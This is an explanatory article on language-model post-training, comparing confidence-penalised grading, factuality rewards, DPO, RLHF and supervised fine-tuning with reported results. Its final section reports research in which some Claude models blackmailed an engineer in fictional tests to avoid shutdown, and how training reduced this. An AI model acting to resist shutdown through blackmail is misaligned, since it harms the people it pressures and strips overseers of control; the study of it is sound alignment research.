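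"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that another benchmark for fabrication wouldn't solve the problem, because the existing ones would still reward guessing. It proposes adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of established benchmarks. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

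Stating the target in the question is important because it lets a single model adapt to every target, answering more freely at 50% than at 90%. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty is heavy, so developers may never agree on which penalty is fair. Testing a model at several stated targets would also show whether it adjusts its answers to its chances of being right.

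The paper proves that these benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the fabrication in current models results from this. Benchmark scores affect a model only through the decisions of the model's developers, but the same grading can train the model directly when developers use it as a verifiable reward in reinforcement learning on factual questions. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search leaves the answer uncertain.

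### Checking the answer against the web

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward that doesn't penalise abstention. They trained Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer and had already been fully post-trained, on prompts from real chatbot conversations. They collected up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt in advance, and a larger language model compared each answer with the most relevant passages. An answer of any length earned 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

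They compared this binary reward with several alternatives. For SFT, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of claims that the web pages supported. DPO used pairs of answers that differed widely in this share. Two other versions of reinforcement learning used the share itself as the reward, or a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

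| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how much people would like the answers. The long answers were mostly biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short ones were replies to factual questions, where the instructions allowed "I don't know".

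Training with the reward for general quality made long answers less accurate. This is clearer evidence than the InstructGPT result, because the researchers started from the same model and changed only the training. It also fits the example of the reward model that failed to distinguish between two dates. In one case Chen and colleagues examined, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

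The reward for supported claims greatly improved accuracy but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true statements that nobody asked for, or by replacing useful details with generalities that are hard to get wrong. The binary reward gives no partial credit for either, and training with it barely changed the AlpacaEval score.

Demonstrations may still reduce fabrication, despite SFT's poor result here. Even the best of eight answers from a model that makes many mistakes usually contains some, so SFT still trained the model to repeat false claims. Chen and colleagues also didn't test demonstrations with "I don't know" in place of the answers that the model lacked. Such demonstrations had worked much better for Gekhman and colleagues, though on a different model and different questions.

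### What does caution cost?

Much of the improvement on short questions came from the model declining to answer. The figures below are calculated from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions that Chen and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter model. PopQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
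|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Training removed about 18 wrong answers for every correct one lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA. The model could still give the correct answers. When told to answer every question, it got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly more than the untrained model under the same instruction. Comparing these figures with the table suggests that about one in 20 abstentions on PopQA, and about one in six on GPQA, withheld a correct answer. Random guessing on GPQA would be right more often, about one time in four, because each question has four options.

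Whether this is an improvement depends on the grading. Giving one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else would favour the untrained model, by 2.4 percentage points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a 50% target, the trained model would score −8.8 on PopQA and 15.9 on GPQA, compared with −50.8 and −1.2 for the untrained model. The trained model's PopQA score would still be negative because only 40.2% of the answers it attempted were correct, so by that standard it was still not cautious enough.

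The binary reward would allow much more caution than this. It gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer, so on its own it doesn't favour attempting a question. Chen and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to preserve the answers the model already gave, and stopped training if performance on any of ten general ability tests fell by more than 10%. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which had few errors because they stated few facts. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

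With a suitable penalty, the model mostly left out claims that were wrong. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. By contrast, when Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious and uncertain, refusals of reasonable requests rose from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals also lowered crowdworkers' ratings the most, so a developer who trains a model to abstain may partly undo that training by then training the model on ordinary preferences.

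## Is reinforcement learning needed, or are comparisons enough?

RLHF adds three things to imitation: comparisons between answers, a separate reward model trained on them, and training on text sampled from the model itself. Several simpler methods leave out at least one of these, so comparing the methods gives some idea of what each addition contributes.

| Method | Comparisons | Separate reward model | The model's own samples |
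|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Yes | No | Not required |
| Best-of-n | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without training on them |
| Filtered SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually in large batches |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, throughout training |

### Choosing among samples

Best-of-n doesn't change the language model. The model generates n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which is how WebGPT produced its best results. The earlier reference model gives a correct date 50% of the time, a made-up date 30% and "I don't know" 20%, with rewards of 1, −2 and 0. Best-of-4 returns the correct date unless all four samples miss it, so it is right $1 - 0.5^4$, or 93.8%, of the time. It returns a made-up date only when all four samples are made up, which happens 0.8% of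 the time.

If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 nats for 64 samples. But drawing 64 samples for every answer takes 64 times as much computation as drawing one, and the method can only pick from the samples it draws. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples.

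Filtered SFT, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, moves the extra sampling and scoring into training. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones. This is ordinary maximum likelihood training on better text. A model that learned to imitate best-of-4 perfectly would give the correct date 93.8% of the time with a single sample. In policy gradient terms, kept answers have weight 1 and discarded answers have weight 0, so training never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer. The model also learns any faults in the best samples, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the best of eight answers.

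### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons directly. The derivation, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also set out, starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

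$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is impossible to compute for real text, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between the rewards of two answers. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_c - h_r)\big)$$

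Here $h_c$ is the log ratio $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen answer, and $h_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected one. In the example with three dates, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ had log ratios of 0.53 for the correct date and −2.47 for the made-up one. Their difference is 3, the same as the difference between the two rewards.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and by more when the model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO therefore learns from bad answers, as RLHF does, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of text, as SFT does. This is called offline training, whereas online training uses new samples from the current model.

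Offline DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, because its loss depends only on how the chosen and rejected answers compare. Suppose that both begin with a probability of 10%, and training reduces the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. At $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the chosen answer is now half as likely. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that nobody compared. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why DPO with a weak KL penalty stopped producing output in the required format. Online training with GRPO penalised each malformed output as soon as the model wrote it.

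### Why should a reward model help at all?

DPO and reward model training both fit the same human choices by maximum likelihood, using the same Bradley-Terry formula. Neither the reward model nor sampling can add information about people's preferences beyond what is in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues therefore point out that it isn't obvious why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning should ever produce a better model than DPO.

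They prove that, under certain assumptions, both routes lead to the same place. Suppose the reward model can express exactly those rewards that DPO can express, which have the form $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two fits then search the same set of functions for the one that best predicts the same choices. Both find $\hat{r} = \beta \ln(\hat{\pi}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the DPO model. Reinforcement learning on that reward has the optimum

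$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat{r}/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\hat{\pi}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \hat{\pi}$$

which is the model DPO had already found. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few kinds of answer. It does require both procedures to reach their exact optimum, and with a reference model it also requires that the network can represent the best solution.

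The researchers then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The DPO model and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same roughly 92,900 comparisons. For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair. DPO trained on these pairs with the same settings as before, so only the training pairs differed.

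When GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts, models trained online had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than models trained offline, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, although nobody had supplied new judgements. A second pass over the original comparisons, with the same number of updates, worked less well. GPT-4o's preferences do not explain this gain, because the extra online round also improved the model's score on the regularised likelihood objective.

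### Six explanations for the gap

One explanation for why reinforcement learning can do better than training directly on comparisons is that a model learns more from its own samples. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified how, since the labels for those samples come from a reward model trained on the data already collected. In principle, a computer could find the best model for a given reward without sampling from that model. But this assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't show that a real training run would find it.

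Offline training may instead fail to keep the model near its reference. The KL penalty is an average over the model's own answers, whereas DPO's loss is computed only on the answers in its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but earlier studies had added to DPO a penalty measured on the model's own samples, and this did not fully close the gap. Their own online and offline runs also used the same form of regularisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) nevertheless favours this explanation. It also cites a 2024 finding by Tang and colleagues that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly account for the gap.

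Another possibility is that online samples make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant in theory, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve even when it already has only one solution. If so, adding more samples should help further. But when the researchers added enough prompts to make the online dataset nearly three times as large, the win rate hardly changed.

Reward models might also benefit more than language models from varied data, and the summaries in the Reddit comparisons came from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset using only the SFT model's summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training still improved the DPO model.

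The fifth hypothesis is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. The researchers compared the usual reward model with two that compute a score from a language model's token probabilities, including DPO's. The usual reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and DPO's was the least. The order was the same when each picked the best of many new summaries. These results support the hypothesis but do not explain why models with the same starting point and data differ, even on familiar kinds of text.

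### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap, which is that judging an output can be simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, a model only has to recognise that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To walk the maze, it has to know the right direction at every junction. To generate text, a language model similarly has to know how good each possible next token is, given everything that may follow. DPO has to learn all this from the comparisons, whereas RLHF needs them only to train the reward model.

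A reward model built from the same network as the language model can represent just as many functions, so it has no automatic advantage. The argument therefore also requires that training favour simple functions and learn them from fewer examples, as many experiments with neural networks suggest it does.

Judging summaries seems to be simpler than writing them, because reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of many summaries almost as well as reward models of its size. Larger reward models didn't noticeably help.

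The researchers also tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one, which should remove the benefit of online training. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the human summary. Judging perfectly would require having that summary, and a model that had it could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

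Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations fit them too. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test had to predict overlap with a summary it wasn't given, so it may have been inaccurate. Training on an inaccurate reward wouldn't help under any of the six explanations. Two-word summaries also leave less room for a model to drift from its training data.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. The reward implied by a DPO model depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, so the model can rank a correct answer above a wrong one without being able to produce it. For example, at $\beta = 1$, the model could score every correct answer one point above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers rose from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

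They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally thought to be hard to find. After training on comparisons, a language model with a billion parameters identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs using its implied reward, but it never generated a valid route itself. A separate reward model was right in 98.0% of pairs.

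Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implied rewards to their dependence on particular words. They trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. Both kinds of reward always chose correctly on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the separate reward models still always chose correctly, but the implied rewards did so only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from other words that could appear in the same place, including its synonyms. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, where different wordings of the same idea tend to be close together.

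This is closely related to the first complaint about SFT, that it penalises "axed" when the demonstration has "cut". DPO trains on comparisons that show which answers are better, but it still learns those preferences by adjusting the probabilities of individual words.

The advantage of a separate reward model depends on the test. These are the accuracies of models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons of chatbot answers:

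| Test | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row counts against any general claim that separate reward models handle unfamiliar text better. Razin and colleagues also accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why RLHF produces better language models than DPO. Their experiments rule it out only as the reason implied rewards are less accurate.

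### When the network or the data falls short

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the assumptions of the equivalence theorem fail. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the language model cannot represent the ideal writer, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, even with unlimited data. Training DPO on online samples doesn't necessarily close that gap. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, DPO has the advantage. Tests with a version of GPT-2 showed the same pattern: RLHF did better when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was limited in what it could learn.

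*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), gives a small example of how DPO goes wrong. Three answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with each answer equally likely and an average reward of 1.

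Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. With $\beta = 1$, DPO fits them by setting $\theta$ to 1, which makes the difference in log-probability between A and C equal to their true difference in reward. The probabilities become 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for C. Training has made B, the best answer, the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.85, although every preference in the data was genuine. With enough data, a separate reward model would learn from the few other comparisons that B is best, and reinforcement learning would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction. Real language models have billions of parameters, but these are also shared among all possible answers.

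When data is scarce, a separate reward model can outperform DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of an idealised method of fitting a separate reward model shrinks roughly as $k \ln d / n$. DPO's error shrinks as $d/n$, because the value of the first token depends on the reference model's behaviour as well as the reward, and therefore on many more features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model's advantage appeared as the data became scarcer.

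Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap between offline and online DPO comes from the reward model alone. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on its choices. Offline DPO won 63.3% of contests on average, and three rounds of online DPO won 72.7%. They then trained a separate reward model on the same fixed comparisons and had DPO match both its estimated probabilities and the original choices. This raised the win rate to 68.0% without new samples, closing about half of the gap. Zhang and colleagues call this result comparable to online DPO, but it is still 4.7 points lower.

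They also found direct evidence that a separate reward model is simpler than a DPO model. When they flipped preference labels at random, the DPO model could memorise them all, while a reward model with the same underlying network did no better than guessing.

A separate reward model can also pass its mistakes on to the model being trained. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the preferences, online DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% reversed, online DPO's win rate fell to 11.3% and offline DPO's to 37.6%. The poor reward model had labelled every new pair, and training treated those labels as certain.

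### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Swamy and colleagues sampled only once, from the model that was about to be trained. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call that arrangement offline, and ask what happens if the samples are refreshed as the model changes. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the source of the reward the same throughout. For ordinary chatbot requests, an existing reward model scored the answers. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the judge:

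| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| DPO, samples from the starting model only | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, samples refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, samples refreshed every update | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Refreshing the samples made a large difference, but refreshing them at every update instead of every tenth barely mattered. The pattern was similar on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer. Accuracy on one test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when training used only samples from the starting model, and to between 57% and 59% with every other method, including DPO with samples refreshed every 100 updates.

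GRPO had no consistent advantage over DPO on fresh samples. GPT-4 rated it slightly lower on the chatbot tests, although GPT-4o gave it the highest Arena-Hard score. *Humanline* (2025) is less favourable to DPO, citing earlier studies in which online DPO closed much but not all of the gap with PPO. It also notes that online training costs more and is less stable.

These results don't contradict the argument that sampling adds no information. The chatbot reward model had been trained on comparisons from outside the experiment, so every score it gave brought in some of the information from them. The mathematics checker had the correct answers, so checking a new attempt gave new information about what the model gets wrong. But the results do show the value of getting feedback on the text a model currently writes. A reward model can give a low score to a fault that appears only halfway through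 training and has no example in a fixed dataset.

Fresh samples contain only answers the model can already write, which may not include good ones. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) found that online methods and mixtures of online and offline data clearly beat purely offline ones, but were often limited by the quality and variety of the model's own answers. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about online preference training in general. A developer may therefore need demonstrations to introduce an ability before comparisons can improve it.

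### Is likelihood itself at fault?

The reward model and DPO both use maximum likelihood, and filtered SFT uses the same loss on text as ordinary SFT. All three can improve on plain imitation because a person or a model has judged which answers are better. The main fault of plain imitation is therefore that it takes a written answer as the target and treats the answer's probability as a measure of quality.

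Another theorem by Swamy and colleagues supports this from the opposite direction. It shows that a simplified version of self-play fine-tuning makes the same updates as SFT on average. Self-play fine-tuning treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one, so it trains on-policy on pairs that nobody has compared. Lowering the probability of every sample regardless of quality is like giving every answer the same reward, which has no effect on average.

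Stiennon and colleagues were right that imitation optimises the wrong objective, but correcting it doesn't require reinforcement learning in the narrow sense of PPO or GRPO. Comparisons correct the objective, and DPO can learn from them directly. Training a separate reward model often produces a better model from the same comparisons, and scoring fresh samples usually improves the result again. It is still unclear how much of that last gain comes from the ease of judging and how much from better control over the model's own text.

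## When does training on demonstrations do as well?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can match reinforcement learning if the demonstrations are good enough. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether they are good enough depends on the model being trained as well as on the text. The demonstrations that worked best often came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### A thousand good examples

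In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, it performed about as well as much larger models. The usual explanation is that a pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs, so SFT only has to teach it what a good answer looks like. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) call SFT in this role a "format teacher" in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

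Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found a limit to this approach in the same year. They trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT, and the models picked up its style much more than its knowledge. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning only had to teach LIMA to use knowledge it already had.

Small datasets have since worked for reasoning too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, cite two projects, s1 and LIMO, that got strong reasoning from 1,000 and 817 examples. But a weak model may again learn only the style. When Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models of different strengths on the same long solutions, the stronger ones learned to backtrack and improved in several subjects, while the weaker ones mostly became more verbose.

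### Does imitation only memorise?

Chu and colleagues tested whether training on one rule prepares a model for another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "slightly left". The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images. The table shows its accuracy under the new rule, counting single steps for navigation:

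| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A loss of navigational skill can't easily explain a fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that could still navigate would also score close to zero if it kept writing "northeast" when the correct answer was "slightly right". *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading, tracing much of SFT's apparent failure to training with fixed instructions, after which models keep applying the old rule even when the instructions change. Varying the instructions during training solved this problem, and demonstrations with worked reasoning helped on harder tasks, such as card games with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched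 or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, a program checked the results and computed the reward. Most of the later studies also use verifiable rewards, so they compare imitation with training on rewards in general and provide only indirect evidence about human feedback. A reward model makes mistakes that a checker does not, and human judgements matter most where no checker exists.

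Stopping training too early can also make imitation look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger model and checked by a program. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in science and programming and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved on all of these. Its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, although the training data contained only mathematics.

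The quality of the solutions mattered a great deal. Training on NuminaMath, a collection with poorer solutions, cut the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the programming score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned general procedures, such as checking its work and trying another approach. Their results show that what a model learns by imitation can carry over to other subjects, but not that it does so as well as what a model learns by reinforcement learning.

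### Giving imitation as many samples

Hou and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other question sets on subjects such as science, planning and common sense. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

SFT first used one correct solution per problem, written either by the stronger model Qwen3-14B or by the model just trained with reinforcement learning. With this data, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on the other subjects. The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the reinforcement learning model and scored 40.1.

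But GRPO had used eight samples per problem, not one. The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT datasets to about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used:

| Source of the demonstrations | One correct solution per problem | As many samples as reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The reinforcement learning model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% that model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
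| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With enough samples, SFT caught up. Its lead of 0.6 points in the best case is about one standard error, and the standard errors don't include chance variation between training runs, so this is best treated as a tie.

In the enlarged datasets, 71% of the solutions had wrong final answers. SFT on only the 39,623 correct solutions performed almost as well as reinforcement learning, and adding the wrong ones made SFT match it. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. Repeated passes over fewer solutions gave worse results for the same amount of computation, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

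The researchers attribute the benefit of more samples to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. Larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. When the researchers removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct answers the model reached using those methods fell from 108 to 40 on one test.

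SFT caught up with reinforcement learning only by copying a model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same problems, so somebody still has to run reinforcement learning first. With Qwen3-14B's solutions alone, SFT remained seven points behind even with the full number of samples. The gap was smaller for a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 39.7 with Qwen3-14B's solutions and 42.5 with reinforcement learning.

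A problem with answer formats probably also lowered SFT's average score. When trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B, the SFT model scored 8.9 points below reinforcement learning, and about 70% of that gap came from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. The SFT model got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options and random guessing would get about 10%. It was probably failing to give its answers in the form the test expected, which is a real fault but a different one from being unable to reason. Chu and colleagues' model may have failed in a similar way by continuing to use compass directions.

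### Weak models and strong ones

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the methods on mathematics problems with images. They drew the data for both from the same source, which provided about 50,000 worked solutions for SFT and 30,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on four tests:

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
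|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT did better than GRPO on the three weaker models and slightly worse on the strongest. If a weak model gets every sample for a problem wrong, GRPO gives them all a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A demonstration gives the model a correct solution it might never have found.

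The same property may help reinforcement learning with stronger models, because GRPO also ignores problems that the model always solves. Hou and colleagues describe this as an implicit filter for problems of medium difficulty and credit the explanation to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026). That paper proposes filtering the SFT data as well to narrow the gap.

Yu and colleagues also found that SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. The difference in example counts exaggerates the efficiency of SFT, because each demonstration was a complete solution, selected for quality, from a model with 7 or 32 billion parameters, whereas GRPO needed only the final answer to each problem. With 10,000 examples or more, SFT levelled off or became slightly worse, while GRPO kept improving.

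### Does imitation make a model forget more?

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. This forgetting can also spoil answers to the new task. For example, if a user wants a mathematics problem solved in lowercase letters only, a model that has improved at mathematics but forgotten how to follow such instructions will fail.

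In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and SFT to train a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the model's existing abilities almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while SFT damaged them.

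They give the explanation mentioned earlier, that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10%, and fails otherwise. If it trains only on its own correct answers until it is always right, it will use A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence KL(new ‖ old) is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the demonstrations all use method B, a model that imitates them perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among models that are always right, the one produced by keeping only the correct samples has the smallest divergence from the old model.

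They also tested whether GRPO caused less forgetting because it trained on the model's own samples or because it put negative weights on bad answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no negative weights, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used negative examples but not the model's own samples behaved like SFT. These results count against Song Lai and colleagues' explanation, which credited the negative examples.

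If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT on suitable demonstrations should work as well as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a simple task in which a small network had to label each handwritten even digit with any even digit, and each odd one with any odd digit. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

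The earlier figure of $R^2 = 0.96$ for KL divergence and forgetting came from this simple task. For language models, $R^2$ was 0.71, so other factors probably matter too. But Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models, which kept their other abilities better when the demonstrations came from models of the same family.

A developer may also be able to get such demonstrations without a reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation whose teacher model can see a demonstration, and reports that this method reduced forgetting.

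### Can demonstrations teach values?

No program can check whether a model has behaved well, so for conduct the choice is closer to the original one between demonstrations and human feedback. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in Anthropic's Claude models, some of which had blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

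The researchers think the behaviour came from pretraining and that later training failed to suppress it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't carry over to models that act on their own. Reinforcement learning can therefore also fail to generalise when its prompts are too narrow.

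Kutasov and colleagues first sampled answers to dilemmas much like those in the tests and kept about 10,000 in which the model behaved well. SFT on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the answers with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because its scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations. When the demonstrations also included explanations of the model's values and reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

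A very different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never had to choose its own actions as it did in the tests. The most important step in writing this data was having Claude revise each answer against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

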